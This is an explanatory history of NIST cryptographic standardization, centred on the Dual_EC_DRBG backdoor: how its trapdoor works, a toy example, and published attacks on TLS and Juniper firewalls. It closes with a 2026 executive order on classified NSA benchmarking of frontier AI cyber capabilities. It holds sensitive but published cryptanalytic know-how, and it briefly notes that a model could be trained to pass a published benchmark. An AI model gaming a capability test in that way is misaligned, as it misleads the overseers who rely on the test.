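NIST published the AES standard, FIPS 197, on 26 November 2001 and announced its approval in the Federal Register on 6 December. The best known attack on the full cipher in ordinary use dates from 2011, when Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger showed how to find a 128-bit key in about 2^126 steps, roughly a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key. A machine that could test 10^18 keys a second would still need about three trillion years.

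The 192- and 256-bit versions have a more embarrassing weakness. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich found an attack on the 256-bit version that takes about 2^100 steps, but the attacker must see data encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen, which a properly designed product never allows. The attack exploits how Rijndael derives its round keys, which Ferguson and his colleagues had criticized during the competition. NIST knew of this criticism before it decided and judged the risk acceptable, and so far that judgment looks right.

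NIST later set up a board to re-examine its cryptographic publications, starting with FIPS 197, the AES standard (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021, *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). By then, NIST's testing program had validated more than 5,770 AES implementations, compared with fewer than 700 for DES over a longer period. Wide use shows that people found the standard useful and trusted it, but it doesn't show how strong the cipher is, since DES was also widely used when Deep Crack broke it.

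NIST commissioned *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), which surveyed organizations that make, integrate or use encryption products and estimated the costs they had avoided because of NIST's AES program. For the 74 respondents whose answers could be converted directly into money, the benefits were 29 times the program's cost. Extending the estimate to all 169 respondents raised the ratio to 70, and extending it to every industry with more than ten respondents raised it to 1,976, or about $250 billion in net benefits. NIST gave the 1,976 ratio in its press release.

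The first of these figures is by far the most reliable. The headline ratio is almost 70 times as large, and the difference comes from assuming that firms which did not respond benefited as much as those that did. The researchers recruited respondents partly through security and standards associations, whose members probably care more about encryption than the average firm. Other NIST projects that economists have assessed in a similar way returned between 3 and 113 times their cost, so 29 is believable, while 1,976 is far above that range. Leech and colleagues nevertheless consider their estimates too low.

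The estimates also depend on what would have happened without AES. Few respondents had wanted stronger keys than Triple DES offered, and high switching costs delayed the move to AES, so many firms might have managed with the old cipher for years. Because the study covers the competition, the standard and its testing program together, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from competing designs rather than from having any sound, shared cipher. A good cipher from an industry committee might have produced much of the same benefit.

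### What the method depended on

Because the interface was fixed, all 15 ciphers had to do the same job on the same inputs. The same tests therefore worked for all of them, and no team could look good by solving an easier problem. The fixed interface also made it clear when a cipher had failed. An attack counted if it recovered a key, or distinguished the output from random data, with less work than trying every key, and a hostile rival could check the claim. But the interface specified only which bits went in and which came out, not how long the calculation took, and the timing attack of 2005 showed that the reviewers had made a mistake about timing.

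Designs also had to be public, including the reference code. US export rules were an obstacle at first, because NIST could send software abroad only to people who agreed to use it just for themselves. The restriction stopped mattering once cryptographers outside the United States wrote their own versions from the published descriptions. They could not have done that with SKIPJACK, which was secret until 1998.

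The competition also needed cryptographers outside NIST to attack the candidates. When NIST's predecessor adopted DES in 1977, there were few cryptographers outside governments. Twenty years later, universities taught the subject and researchers met every year at conferences such as CRYPTO. Even so, few academics attended the Gaithersburg workshop, so NIST held all three AES conferences alongside meetings that cryptographers were already attending, and drew between 180 and 230 people to each. In the second round, it received 136 sets of comments on the finalists. An agency that held the same contest in a field with only a few dozen experts, most of them employed by the entrants, would get far less outside scrutiny of the candidates.

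Finally, the attackers needed time. They had just over two years between the publication of the candidates and the choice of Rijndael. Smid notes that evaluating a cipher generally takes several years, but he feared that a longer contest would lose people's interest. Participants in New York worried that the analysis had been too limited, and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, suggested that NIST encourage more analysis after publishing the standard. NIST could be patient because it had Triple DES to fall back on. The team had considered standardizing Triple DES if none of the candidates proved both faster and more secure.

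## How did a suspected backdoor enter a NIST standard?

NIST chose its random number generators without a competition. In June 2006 it published four in SP 800-90 (now SP 800-90A), including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. Whoever chose two constants in its design could have kept a secret number and used it to predict all the generator's later output, including the keys people make from that output. Cryptographers call this a trapdoor or backdoor. Researchers warned about it before and after publication, but NIST didn't tell people to stop using the generator until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

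### How the trapdoor works

A generator of this kind keeps a secret number, its state, which starts as a random seed. At each request it calculates output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, so the output must not reveal the state.

Dual_EC_DRBG relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding n copies of a point P gives the point nP. A computer can find nP quickly even when n is 256 bits long, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to work back from P and nP to n. NIST's standard fixed two public points, P and Q. If x( ) means the first coordinate of a point and s is the secret state, a request for up to 30 bytes takes three steps:

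1. Compute r = x(sP).
2. Output x(rQ), leaving out its first 16 bits.
3. Replace s with x(rP).

The output depends on rQ and the next state depends on rP, and an ordinary user can't see how these two points are related. But P always equals dQ for some number d, and a person who knows d can compute rP from rQ without learning s or r, because d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP. The first coordinate of rP is the next state.

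A toy example shows how the backdoor works. It uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, with Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 2, then 2P = (16, 13), so r = 16. The first coordinate of 16Q = (10, 11) is the output, 10, and the first coordinate of 16P = (7, 11) is the new state, 7. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees the 10 can put it into the curve's equation and get two possible points, (10, 6) and (10, 11). Tripling either one gives a point whose first coordinate is 7, the new state.

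On the real curve, the eavesdropper must also guess the 16 missing bits. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) calculate in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* that only about half of the 2^16 (65,536) possible values belong to points on the curve, which leaves roughly 2^15 candidates for the next state. The eavesdropper computes the next output from each candidate and keeps the candidate whose output matches the generator's.

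The number d exists for every choice of P and Q. Computing it from the two points would take around 2^128 steps, but a designer who picks d first and uses it to compute one point from the other already knows it. An honest designer can show publicly that they did not do this by deriving Q from the hash of a random string, so nobody can choose how Q relates to P.

### Three standards bodies

Dual_EC_DRBG entered the standards system through X9, a consensus body that ANSI accredits to write standards for the financial industry. X9 began work on random number generation in 1998, and its draft included the generator by 2003. John Kelsey, one of the two named authors of SP 800-90, both from NIST, said in a 2015 talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that the NSA had provided two of the document's four generators and NIST the other two. Outsiders had to pay to read ANSI standards,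 and Kelsey later said that the public review of them was "not very public".

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how Dual_EC_DRBG reached ISO. In 2003 ISO had its own draft standard on random numbers, which did not include the generator, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached 153 pages based on the ANSI draft, including Dual_EC_DRBG with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO's 2005 standard included the generator, a year before NIST's did. ANSI published its final version in 2007.

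Two consensus bodies also adopted the generator, which weakens the argument that industry would have caught the flaw. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014, thought the committee had contributed to the problem. He wrote that standards committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal that has one determined supporter and "seems harmless". NIST was supposed to use its own judgment, but it adopted too much of the committee's text.

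This arrangement also gave contributors little reason to attack each other's designs. In the AES competition, a successful attack eliminated a rival, but SP 800-90 had room for all four generators, and NIST's staff concentrated on their own. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company with patents on elliptic-curve methods, had recognized the trapdoor by January 2005. They took part in the ANSI discussions but, according to Bernstein and colleagues, apparently did not report the trapdoor there. Instead, Certicom applied for a patent on ways to use and avoid it. Brown later said the patent was one of his ways of making the possibility public, "at first quietly".

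### Warnings that changed little

In October 2004, Kelsey wrote to Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, to ask where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said that Q could also be generated in a more standard way, but that the NSA had blocked that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Anyone who holds such a private key can use the trapdoor. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the significance of this reply at the time.

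In 2005 Niels Ferguson, who had attacked Rijndael during the AES competition, reported the trapdoor to the ANSI committee. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices with those points to qualify for government validation. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. It also validated products using this generator only if they used the NSA's points, so companies that wanted to sell such products to federal customers had to use them.

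Other researchers noticed that the output was not random enough. Each 30-byte output has 65,536 possible completions. About half of them are points on the curve, but the exact number varies, so some outputs are slightly more likely than others, typically by about 0.4 percent. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper in which he called the generator flawed because of this bias, though he thought the practical impact modest. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven published a stronger attack. NIST issued the standard in June with the bias still in it. The obvious repair was to drop far more bits from each output, which would also have closed the trapdoor. If the generator had dropped half of the 256 bits, someone who knew d would have had to try up to 2^128 guesses instead of 2^16. Felten reported that the NSA had told NIST the repair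 was unnecessary.

In March 2007 NIST added step 3 to the generator, which made the trapdoor more useful. Programs may mix extra data, such as the time, into the state at each request. Without step 3, the 2006 version kept r as its state and mixed the extra data into r before the next calculation. An eavesdropper who knew rP but not r could not calculate the result. With step 3, the eavesdropper gets the new state as before and only has to guess the extra data. NIST said the change was meant to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state. It does, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done the same without repairing the trapdoor.

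Ferguson and Dan Shumow, both then at Microsoft, described the trapdoor in a short talk at the CRYPTO conference that August. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting it. In November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Wired readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm. The ANSI committee also decided to leave its standard unchanged.

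### The Snowden documents and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a secret program to make commercial encryption easier for the agency to break, partly by influencing standards. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers described in 2007. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. NIST removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015.

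NIST's testing program had validated more than 50 products that included the generator, and RSA Security had made it the default in some versions of BSAFE, a library that other companies build into their software. Many cryptographers had nonetheless assumed since 2007 that nobody used it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default. Two months later RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that the company sold its encryption tools increasingly to the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default had helped it meet certification requirements. Both accounts may be true. If Coviello was right, federal purchasing helped to spread Dual_EC_DRBG, as it had helped to spread AES.

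### How NIST's advisers explained the failure

In 2014, NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to review the agency's cryptographic work. Staff briefed them frankly, but lawyers had not yet cleared many of the original emails and drafts, so the panel relied largely on NIST's own reconstruction of events.

Part of the explanation is that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it adopted the generator. Bernstein and colleagues quote an internal draft of the ANSI text in which Kelsey began a note in the passage on generators of this type with "Okay, so here's the limit of my competence". He asked for someone with the right mathematics to check it and suggested, among others, "one of the NSA guys", although the NSA had supplied the design.

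NIST also trusted the NSA more than the situation justified. A NIST staff member told the panel that NIST had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" It should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely, and the Defense Department was already using the generator in its existing form. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, thought existing equipment was a very weak reason to keep the NSA's points. Two devices can exchange messages even if they generate their random numbers differently, so NIST could have let the NSA keep its points and given everyone else new ones. Felten suggested that NIST could have picked the new points in a public ceremony.

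The staff also blamed an inward-looking editing committee that discounted outside criticism. They blamed poor records as well, because different people had raised the same problems several times and nobody had kept track of what became of them. Even the advisers' report gives three different years, 1998, 1999 and 2003, for the start of NIST's work with the ANSI committee.

Outside cryptographers had identified both flaws without a competition to encourage them. NIST's response was the larger failure. NIST had published a report explaining its choice of AES, but it gave no comparable public explanation for keeping Dual_EC_DRBG. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another panel member, noted that NIST later struggled to document what it had decided and why. A competition would not have guaranteed a better decision, but it would have made a bad one much harder to overlook. The affair led NIST to publish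 its principles for cryptographic standards in 2016.

### Could an eavesdropper use it in practice?

Shumow and Ferguson had shown how to predict the generator's output, but not how to break a real connection. Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. When a TLS connection begins, the server sends some random bytes unencrypted. It usually takes its secret values from the same generator, so an eavesdropper who can work out the generator's state from the visible bytes can calculate those values.

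The researchers did not know d for NIST's points, so they replaced P and Q in four software libraries with their own points, for which they knew d. They then attacked the libraries with a cluster of 16 processors. The table gives the worst-case times.

| Library | Useful random bytes visible | Time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
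| Microsoft SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using one connection | About 30 | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL after repair, extra data known | 32 | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL after repair, exact time unknown | 32 | 83 minutes |

Small details of the software greatly affected how hard the attack was. The Java version of BSAFE reveals two bytes fewer than a full output, which multiplies the number of guesses by 65,536. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and a process number into each request, and each bit of the counter or process number that the eavesdropper does not know doubles the work. The OpenSSL results are hypothetical because the government-validated version failed its own self-test whenever a user turned Dual_EC_DRBG on, and the researchers had to fix it before they could attack it.

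For the other libraries, the attack cost no more than about a dollar of electricity per connection. It works on recorded traffic, so an eavesdropper could store messages and decrypt them years later. If the server used one of two common signature methods, the eavesdropper could also calculate its long-term signing key and impersonate it.

The number of people exposed is harder to estimate. The researchers contacted 8 million servers and found only 386 with a marker that BSAFE for Java adds to connections by default. This suggests that few ordinary websites ran that version of BSAFE, but it does not measure total use, because the search would have missed other libraries and machines that cannot be reached from the public internet.

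In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which organizations use to link their offices over encrypted connections. Checkoway and another group of researchers analyzed the software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q instead of the NSA's, and had said that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it. But the second generator never ran because of a programming error. In 2012 an intruder had also replaced Juniper's Q with another. The researchers installed a Q for which they knew d on a real firewall, and could then decrypt a connection by listening to that connection alone. They concluded that whoever chose Q could have done the same since 2008.

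The intruder could take over the trapdoor by changing a single constant, without knowing the NSA's secret. That weakens the argument that a government can safely keep a trapdoor for itself. The study did not establish who changed the constant or what they read.

### Did the NSA plant the trapdoor?

The mathematics proves that whoever generated the points could have kept the key to a trapdoor, but not that anyone did. Nobody has published that key, d, for NIST's points.

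Emails and NIST's own account show that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points, stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q, and pressed NIST to keep the existing points. A leaked budget document confirms that the agency had a program to influence standards for commercial encryption. The claim linking that program to this generator rests on the Times's account of classified memos, and the claim about the RSA payment rests on Reuters's reporting.

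A 2008 proposal to change TLS is more ambiguous. An NSA employee and an outside consultant proposed "Extended Random", which would make computers send longer random values at the start of a connection. The Defense Department had requested and funded the proposal. It would have reduced an eavesdropper's work from 2^31 steps to 2^15 against a library that revealed only 28 bytes. *Extended Random* (2014), a web page by researchers who studied the proposal, reports no security benefit and offers two explanations: the NSA wrongly believed that longer values made TLS safer, or it wanted to make attacks on Dual_EC_DRBG easier. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal, although RSA wrote code for it.

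Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to touch something so ugly and slow. (Checkoway and colleagues put it at about a hundred times slower than the alternatives, even with every known optimization.) He also said others were free to use their own points, but under NIST's rules only products with the NSA's points could be validated. George's account could explain why the NSA asked NIST to include the algorithm. It doesn't explain why the agency kept Johnson quiet or, if Reuters was right, paid RSA to make such a slow generator the default.

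NIST's advisers did not all agree on whether the NSA had planted a backdoor or how NIST had behaved. Ronald Rivest thought the standard "almost certainly" contained an NSA backdoor, and Felten thought it highly likely. Lipner saw no clear signs that either the NSA or NIST had tried to undermine the algorithm. Felten believed NIST's staff had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

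## What powers does the NSA have, and what changed after 2013?

By law, the NSA advises NIST on cryptographic standards for civilian federal systems, and NIST may reject the advice. The NSA itself has authority over national security systems. This division dates from January 1988, so NIST was already free to refuse Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. However, it lacked the specialists to see why it should. Since 2013, NIST has put more money into cryptography and published rules for handling outside contributions, including the NSA's. An executive order of June 2026 reversed the two agencies' roles for frontier AI, so that the NSA's director sets a secret threshold for models' cyber capabilities and NIST only gives advice.

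### What the NSA did to DES

Suspicion of the NSA dates back to the first federal cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, publicly asked for designs and got few responses. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted the cipher that became DES. The Bureau had the NSA help evaluate it. Critics later alleged that the NSA had forced IBM to shorten the key and had planted a trapdoor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) publicly summarizes a classified investigation of these claims.

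The investigators found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. The compromise reduced the work of searching every key by a factor of 256, and the NSA's preferred length would have reduced it by a factor of 65,536.

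At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought that a machine to search all the DES keys would cost $10 to $12 million and take two to ten years to build. Each search would then take between six months and ten years. Most scientists the investigators consulted expected DES to be good enough for at least five to ten years. That forecast was reasonable, but DES was still a federal standard in 1998, when a machine called Deep Crack, built for about $250,000, broke it.

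DES also uses eight small tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. IBM would not publish all its reasons for choosing their contents, because the NSA had asked it to keep some findings from testing secret. A likely explanation emerged around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a user to encrypt many pairs of texts that differ in chosen bits, and studies how the outputs differ. If an S-box turns one difference into another more often than chance would, the attacker can use the pattern to work out part of the key.

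IBM's designers already knew about this attack in 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, told them this shortly before their book went to press. Coppersmith writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the attack requires more than 10^15 bytes of text chosen by the attacker, which would take over thirty years to encrypt at a million bytes a second.

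DES therefore resisted clever shortcuts but could be broken by a large enough computer, which would have suited an agency with more computing power than anyone else. Anyone could calculate how much the shorter key weakened DES, but the S-boxes, which were good, looked suspicious for more than a decade because nobody would explain them. The episode may also have taught the wrong lesson, because when the NSA declined to explain the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, people inclined to trust it could point to a case in which its silence had been harmless.

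### The 1987 Act and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984 a directive from President Reagan gave the NSA control over all government computers that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, and a second directive extended its authority to some systems outside government. Congress responded by passing the Computer Security Act of 1987. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, describes the directives and the law on its page of the same name.

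The U.S. *Computer Security Act of 1987* put the Bureau of Standards in charge of standards for unclassified federal systems. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", and on its security guidelines only as far as the Bureau judged them suitable. The NSA got a seat on a new advisory board, and agencies had to send the NSA their security plans for comment.

Fifteen months later the two agencies signed a memorandum that blurred the division. It set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review technical security methods before NIST made them public and check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime. Raymond Kammer, NIST's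 acting director, told reporters that the agreement "provides a structure for discussions" where secret and civilian concerns conflicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testified for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that NIST seemed to have given the NSA more than the consultative role Congress intended. The President had to give public notice to overrule a standard, but under the memorandum a standard could be stopped without public notice before the Secretary of Commerce issued it. NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research projects, not standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still cause long delays, and that the memorandum listed research duties for the NSA but none for NIST. He acknowledged that NIST might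 keep firm control in practice.

### The Clipper chip

EPIC traces the Clipper chip to that working group. The tamper-resistant chip ran SKIPJACK, the NSA's secret cipher. In 1994 the Secretary of Commerce approved the scheme as FIPS 185, the Escrowed Encryption Standard.

Each chip had its own key, split into two halves. NIST was to hold one half and the Treasury the other, and agents with legal authority to wiretap could ask for both. At the start of a conversation, the chip sent a block of data from which anyone with the two halves could recover the key for that conversation. The receiving chip refused to decrypt unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct. Matt Blaze found that a user who tried about 65,536 made-up blocks could expect to find one that passed this check but was useless to the agents.

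FIPS 185 was voluntary, and few people bought the chip. The standard still damaged NIST, which had agreed to standardize a cipher it could not publish and to keep half the keys. FIPS 185 stayed on NIST's list for two decades. In February 2015, NIST reported that it had proposed withdrawing the standard along with five other old ones.

### Who decides now

Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, partly so that civilian standards remain compatible with those for classified systems. NIST's 2016 process document, IR 7977, describes monthly meetings between technical staff from the two agencies. Under that process, NSA employees may comment on drafts, write standards with NIST's staff or submit algorithms, but NIST decides what goes into the standard.

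A committee chaired by the Defense Department sets policy for national security systems. The NSA runs its secretariat, while NIST attends as an observer and comments on drafts. The committee's rules still specify NIST's algorithms, and the NSA has approved some of them for information up to Top Secret. The NSA's reliance on AES is some evidence that it considers the cipher strong, because a weakness would expose the government's own secrets. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a trapdoor that only its owner can open, and the Defense Department also used Dual_EC_DRBG.

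### What NIST's advisers asked for in 2014

The seven outside experts who reviewed the Dual_EC_DRBG affair had to report separately because federal law on advisory committees did not let them issue a joint report. On 10 June 2014, NIST released five compressed files of emails, drafts and meeting notes to them, 222 megabytes in all (NIST, 2016). Their reports came in between 6 and 20 June, so none of them had the files for more than ten days before submitting a report.

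NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the advisory board that had appointed the experts, made recommendations that July based on their reports. The table lists some of the experts' and the board's requests alongside NIST's February 2015 reply.

| Request | NIST's reply |
|---|---|
| Hire more cryptographers and use more outside experts | Put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work, inside and outside the agency |
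| Be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it | Began revising its memorandum with the NSA |
| Document decisions and answer every comment | Promised to disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbids it |
| Consider whether participants can appeal | Promised appeals on whether NIST had followed its process, but not on a standard's content |
| Use open competitions where appropriate | Agreed to use them where experts had not yet settled on an approach |
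| Generate new elliptic curves in public | Planned a workshop and a request for comments, and said it knew of no attack on the old curves |

The committee wrote of the NSA's advice that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". NIST had had the legal right to do so since 1988 but lacked the expertise. The money was therefore probably the most useful reform, provided that NIST spent it on people with the missing skills. Willie May, the acting director, agreed in NIST's press release on the report that the agency had to strengthen its own expertise to reach independent conclusions.

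The request about curves concerned an older problem, which was that NIST's recommended curves depend on constants that the NSA supplied without fully explaining them. NIST called the questions about the constants' origin legitimate. In 2023 it approved additional curves, including one based on a design by Daniel Bernstein, so users now have a choice.

### The principles of 2016

The final version of IR 7977 is based on nine principles: transparency, openness, balance, integrity, technical merit, global acceptability, usability, continuous improvement, and respect for innovation and intellectual property. Most are too general to settle a dispute. The useful parts are the specific commitments NIST attached to them, several of which correspond to mistakes it made with Dual_EC_DRBG.

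The specification of a new algorithm must now explain where its constants came from. If another agency's employees designed the algorithm, NIST will name the agency, even where the law forbids naming the employees. NIST must publish and respond to comments on a draft, and explain substantive changes. A new FIPS gets at least 90 days of public comment and a new Special Publication at least 30. NIST also promised not to "knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties".

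If these rules had applied in 2006, NIST would have had to tell readers that the NSA designed the generator and explain how the point Q was generated. "In a secure, classified way" would clearly have been an inadequate explanation. NIST would also have had to reply publicly to the cryptographers who reported the biased output. The rules are weak on classified information. If the NSA gives NIST a secret reason for a change, NIST has promised only to make "every effort" to publish a meaningful summary. The AES team worried about the same problem in the 1990s and found no solution.

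Some of the reforms also seem incomplete. The 2016 document does not describe the appeals mechanism that NIST had promised a year earlier. NIST also committed to reviewing the document every five years, so reviews were due in 2021 and 2026. But in May 2026 the latest news on the project's web page (NIST, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2016) was still the release of the original. NIST has been more diligent about reviewing its technical publications. Its page of reviews (NIST, 2021) shows, for example, that it invited comments in July 2025 on a ten-year-old guide to managing keys and posted those it received.

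### The SHA-3 dispute

NIST's credibility was tested before the advisers had even met, over SHA-3, a family of hash functions it had chosen in another open competition. Keccak, whose designers included Joan Daemen of the AES team, won in 2012. It has an internal state of 1,600 bits. It mixes each block of the message into one part of the state, and never directly into the rest, which is called the capacity. With a capacity of c bits, a general attack takes about 2^(c/2) steps. A larger capacity is safer but makes the function slower, because each block holds less of the message.

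In August 2013 John Kelsey presented NIST's plan to reduce the capacities. For the version with 512-bit fingerprints, the capacity would have fallen from 1,024 bits to 512. Each block would have held 1,088 bits of the message instead of 576, making the function almost twice as fast on long files. But constructing a file to match a given fingerprint would have taken about 2^256 steps instead of 2^512. For the 256-bit version, the number of steps would have dropped from 2^256 to 2^128.

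There was a good case for the plan. Nobody can carry out 2^128 steps, and finding two files with the same hash in the 256-bit version already took no more than that. Keccak's designers also supported the change. But NIST was altering a winner after the contest, and two weeks later the Snowden documents made any cut in security look sinister. By November NIST had dropped the plan. The final standard, FIPS 202 (2015), keeps the original capacities in its four main functions and uses the smaller ones in two others, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, which are named for their strength.

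Critics got NIST to change its plan for SHA-3 in about three months, whereas warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG had gone unheeded for years. Nobody produced evidence that the NSA was behind the SHA-3 plan, and the critics had no attack to demonstrate. They won mainly because NIST could no longer rely on people's trust. As a result, users got slower functions with a security margin they will probably never need.

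### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, asked NIST for records of the NSA's part in choosing post-quantum algorithms. NIST did not produce them, and in August 2022 he sued the agency in federal court in Washington under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST then released documents in batches. A few months before the lawsuit, the NSA's head of cybersecurity, Rob Joyce, had told Bloomberg that the new algorithms contained no backdoors.

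In 2023 Bernstein also argued that NIST had overestimated the security of the smallest version of Kyber, the algorithm behind FIPS 203, by multiplying two figures that it should have added. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum project, replied that the question had no scientifically certain answer and that the agency disagreed with Bernstein's analysis. Bernstein had a motive to criticize Kyber, because he co-designed NTRU Prime, a rival that NIST passed over. But anyone can check his arithmetic, and AES entrants with the same motive found real flaws in each other's ciphers.

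His requests for records are harder to settle because NIST promised only partial disclosure in its 2016 rules. It promised to disclose comments on drafts and acknowledge contributions that significantly affect a standard, but not to release minutes of its monthly meetings with the NSA. When somebody requests records of the two agencies' joint work, both normally review them before release and may black out parts, so the NSA helps decide what the public learns about its own influence. The reforms were meant to let outsiders rule out improper influence. A slow or incomplete release prevents that, though it is not evidence of a trapdoor.

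### A secret threshold for AI models

NIST's reforms do not cover the government's newest arrangement for testing AI. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with models that have advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It required the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, to create a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. They had to consult NIST and several White House officials.

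The process sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. NIST is not listed among those consulted.

Under a voluntary process, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as power grid operators or banks, which the developer and the government select together.

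The NSA's authority in cryptography depends on who owns a computer and what it is used for, whereas its authority under the order depends on what a model can do. The NSA therefore judges products that private companies will sell to private customers. The 1987 Act was meant to keep the agency out of civilian computer security, but it probably does not forbid these judgments, because the order creates no standard for federal computers.

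There are serious reasons for secrecy. Hickok (2026) opposes the arrangement but grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to pass a published test, or an attacker could use the test to train a model to do what it measures.

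These reasons justify hiding the test questions more than the rest of an AI benchmark. Kerckhoffs's principle is that only a cipher's key should need to be secret. Similarly, the government could publish what the benchmark measures, how it is scored and roughly where the threshold lies, and keep the particular targets and exploits classified. Experts could then criticize the method without learning the answers. The analogy is loose, because a precise description of a dangerous skill may help an attacker in a way that a description of AES does not.

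Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. Smaller companies and researchers would not know what the threshold was or whether the NSA applied it consistently. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the agencies decide what is appropriate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. The order's wording is less clear. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, and the next paragraph says "the Federal Government" determines whether a given model qualifies. But the order doesn't name anyone else to make that decision, so the objection is probably right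 in practice.

As a remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes assessments by federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of industry than of the NSA. The government tried something similar with SKIPJACK, and the outside experts' favorable report changed few minds. Outside assessors might well improve the benchmark, but people who can't see the evidence would still have to trust them.

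Neither objection addresses the NSA's divided interests, which led to the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful both for protecting American systems and for breaking into foreign ones, and a lower threshold would give the agency early access to more models. The order requires that access to come with appropriate limits on use, but does not specify them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the benchmark and the framework. It noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model" or provide new money, and that the scheme would miss dangerous models if major developers did not take part. In October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that there were still no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and asked that NIST write and publish them.

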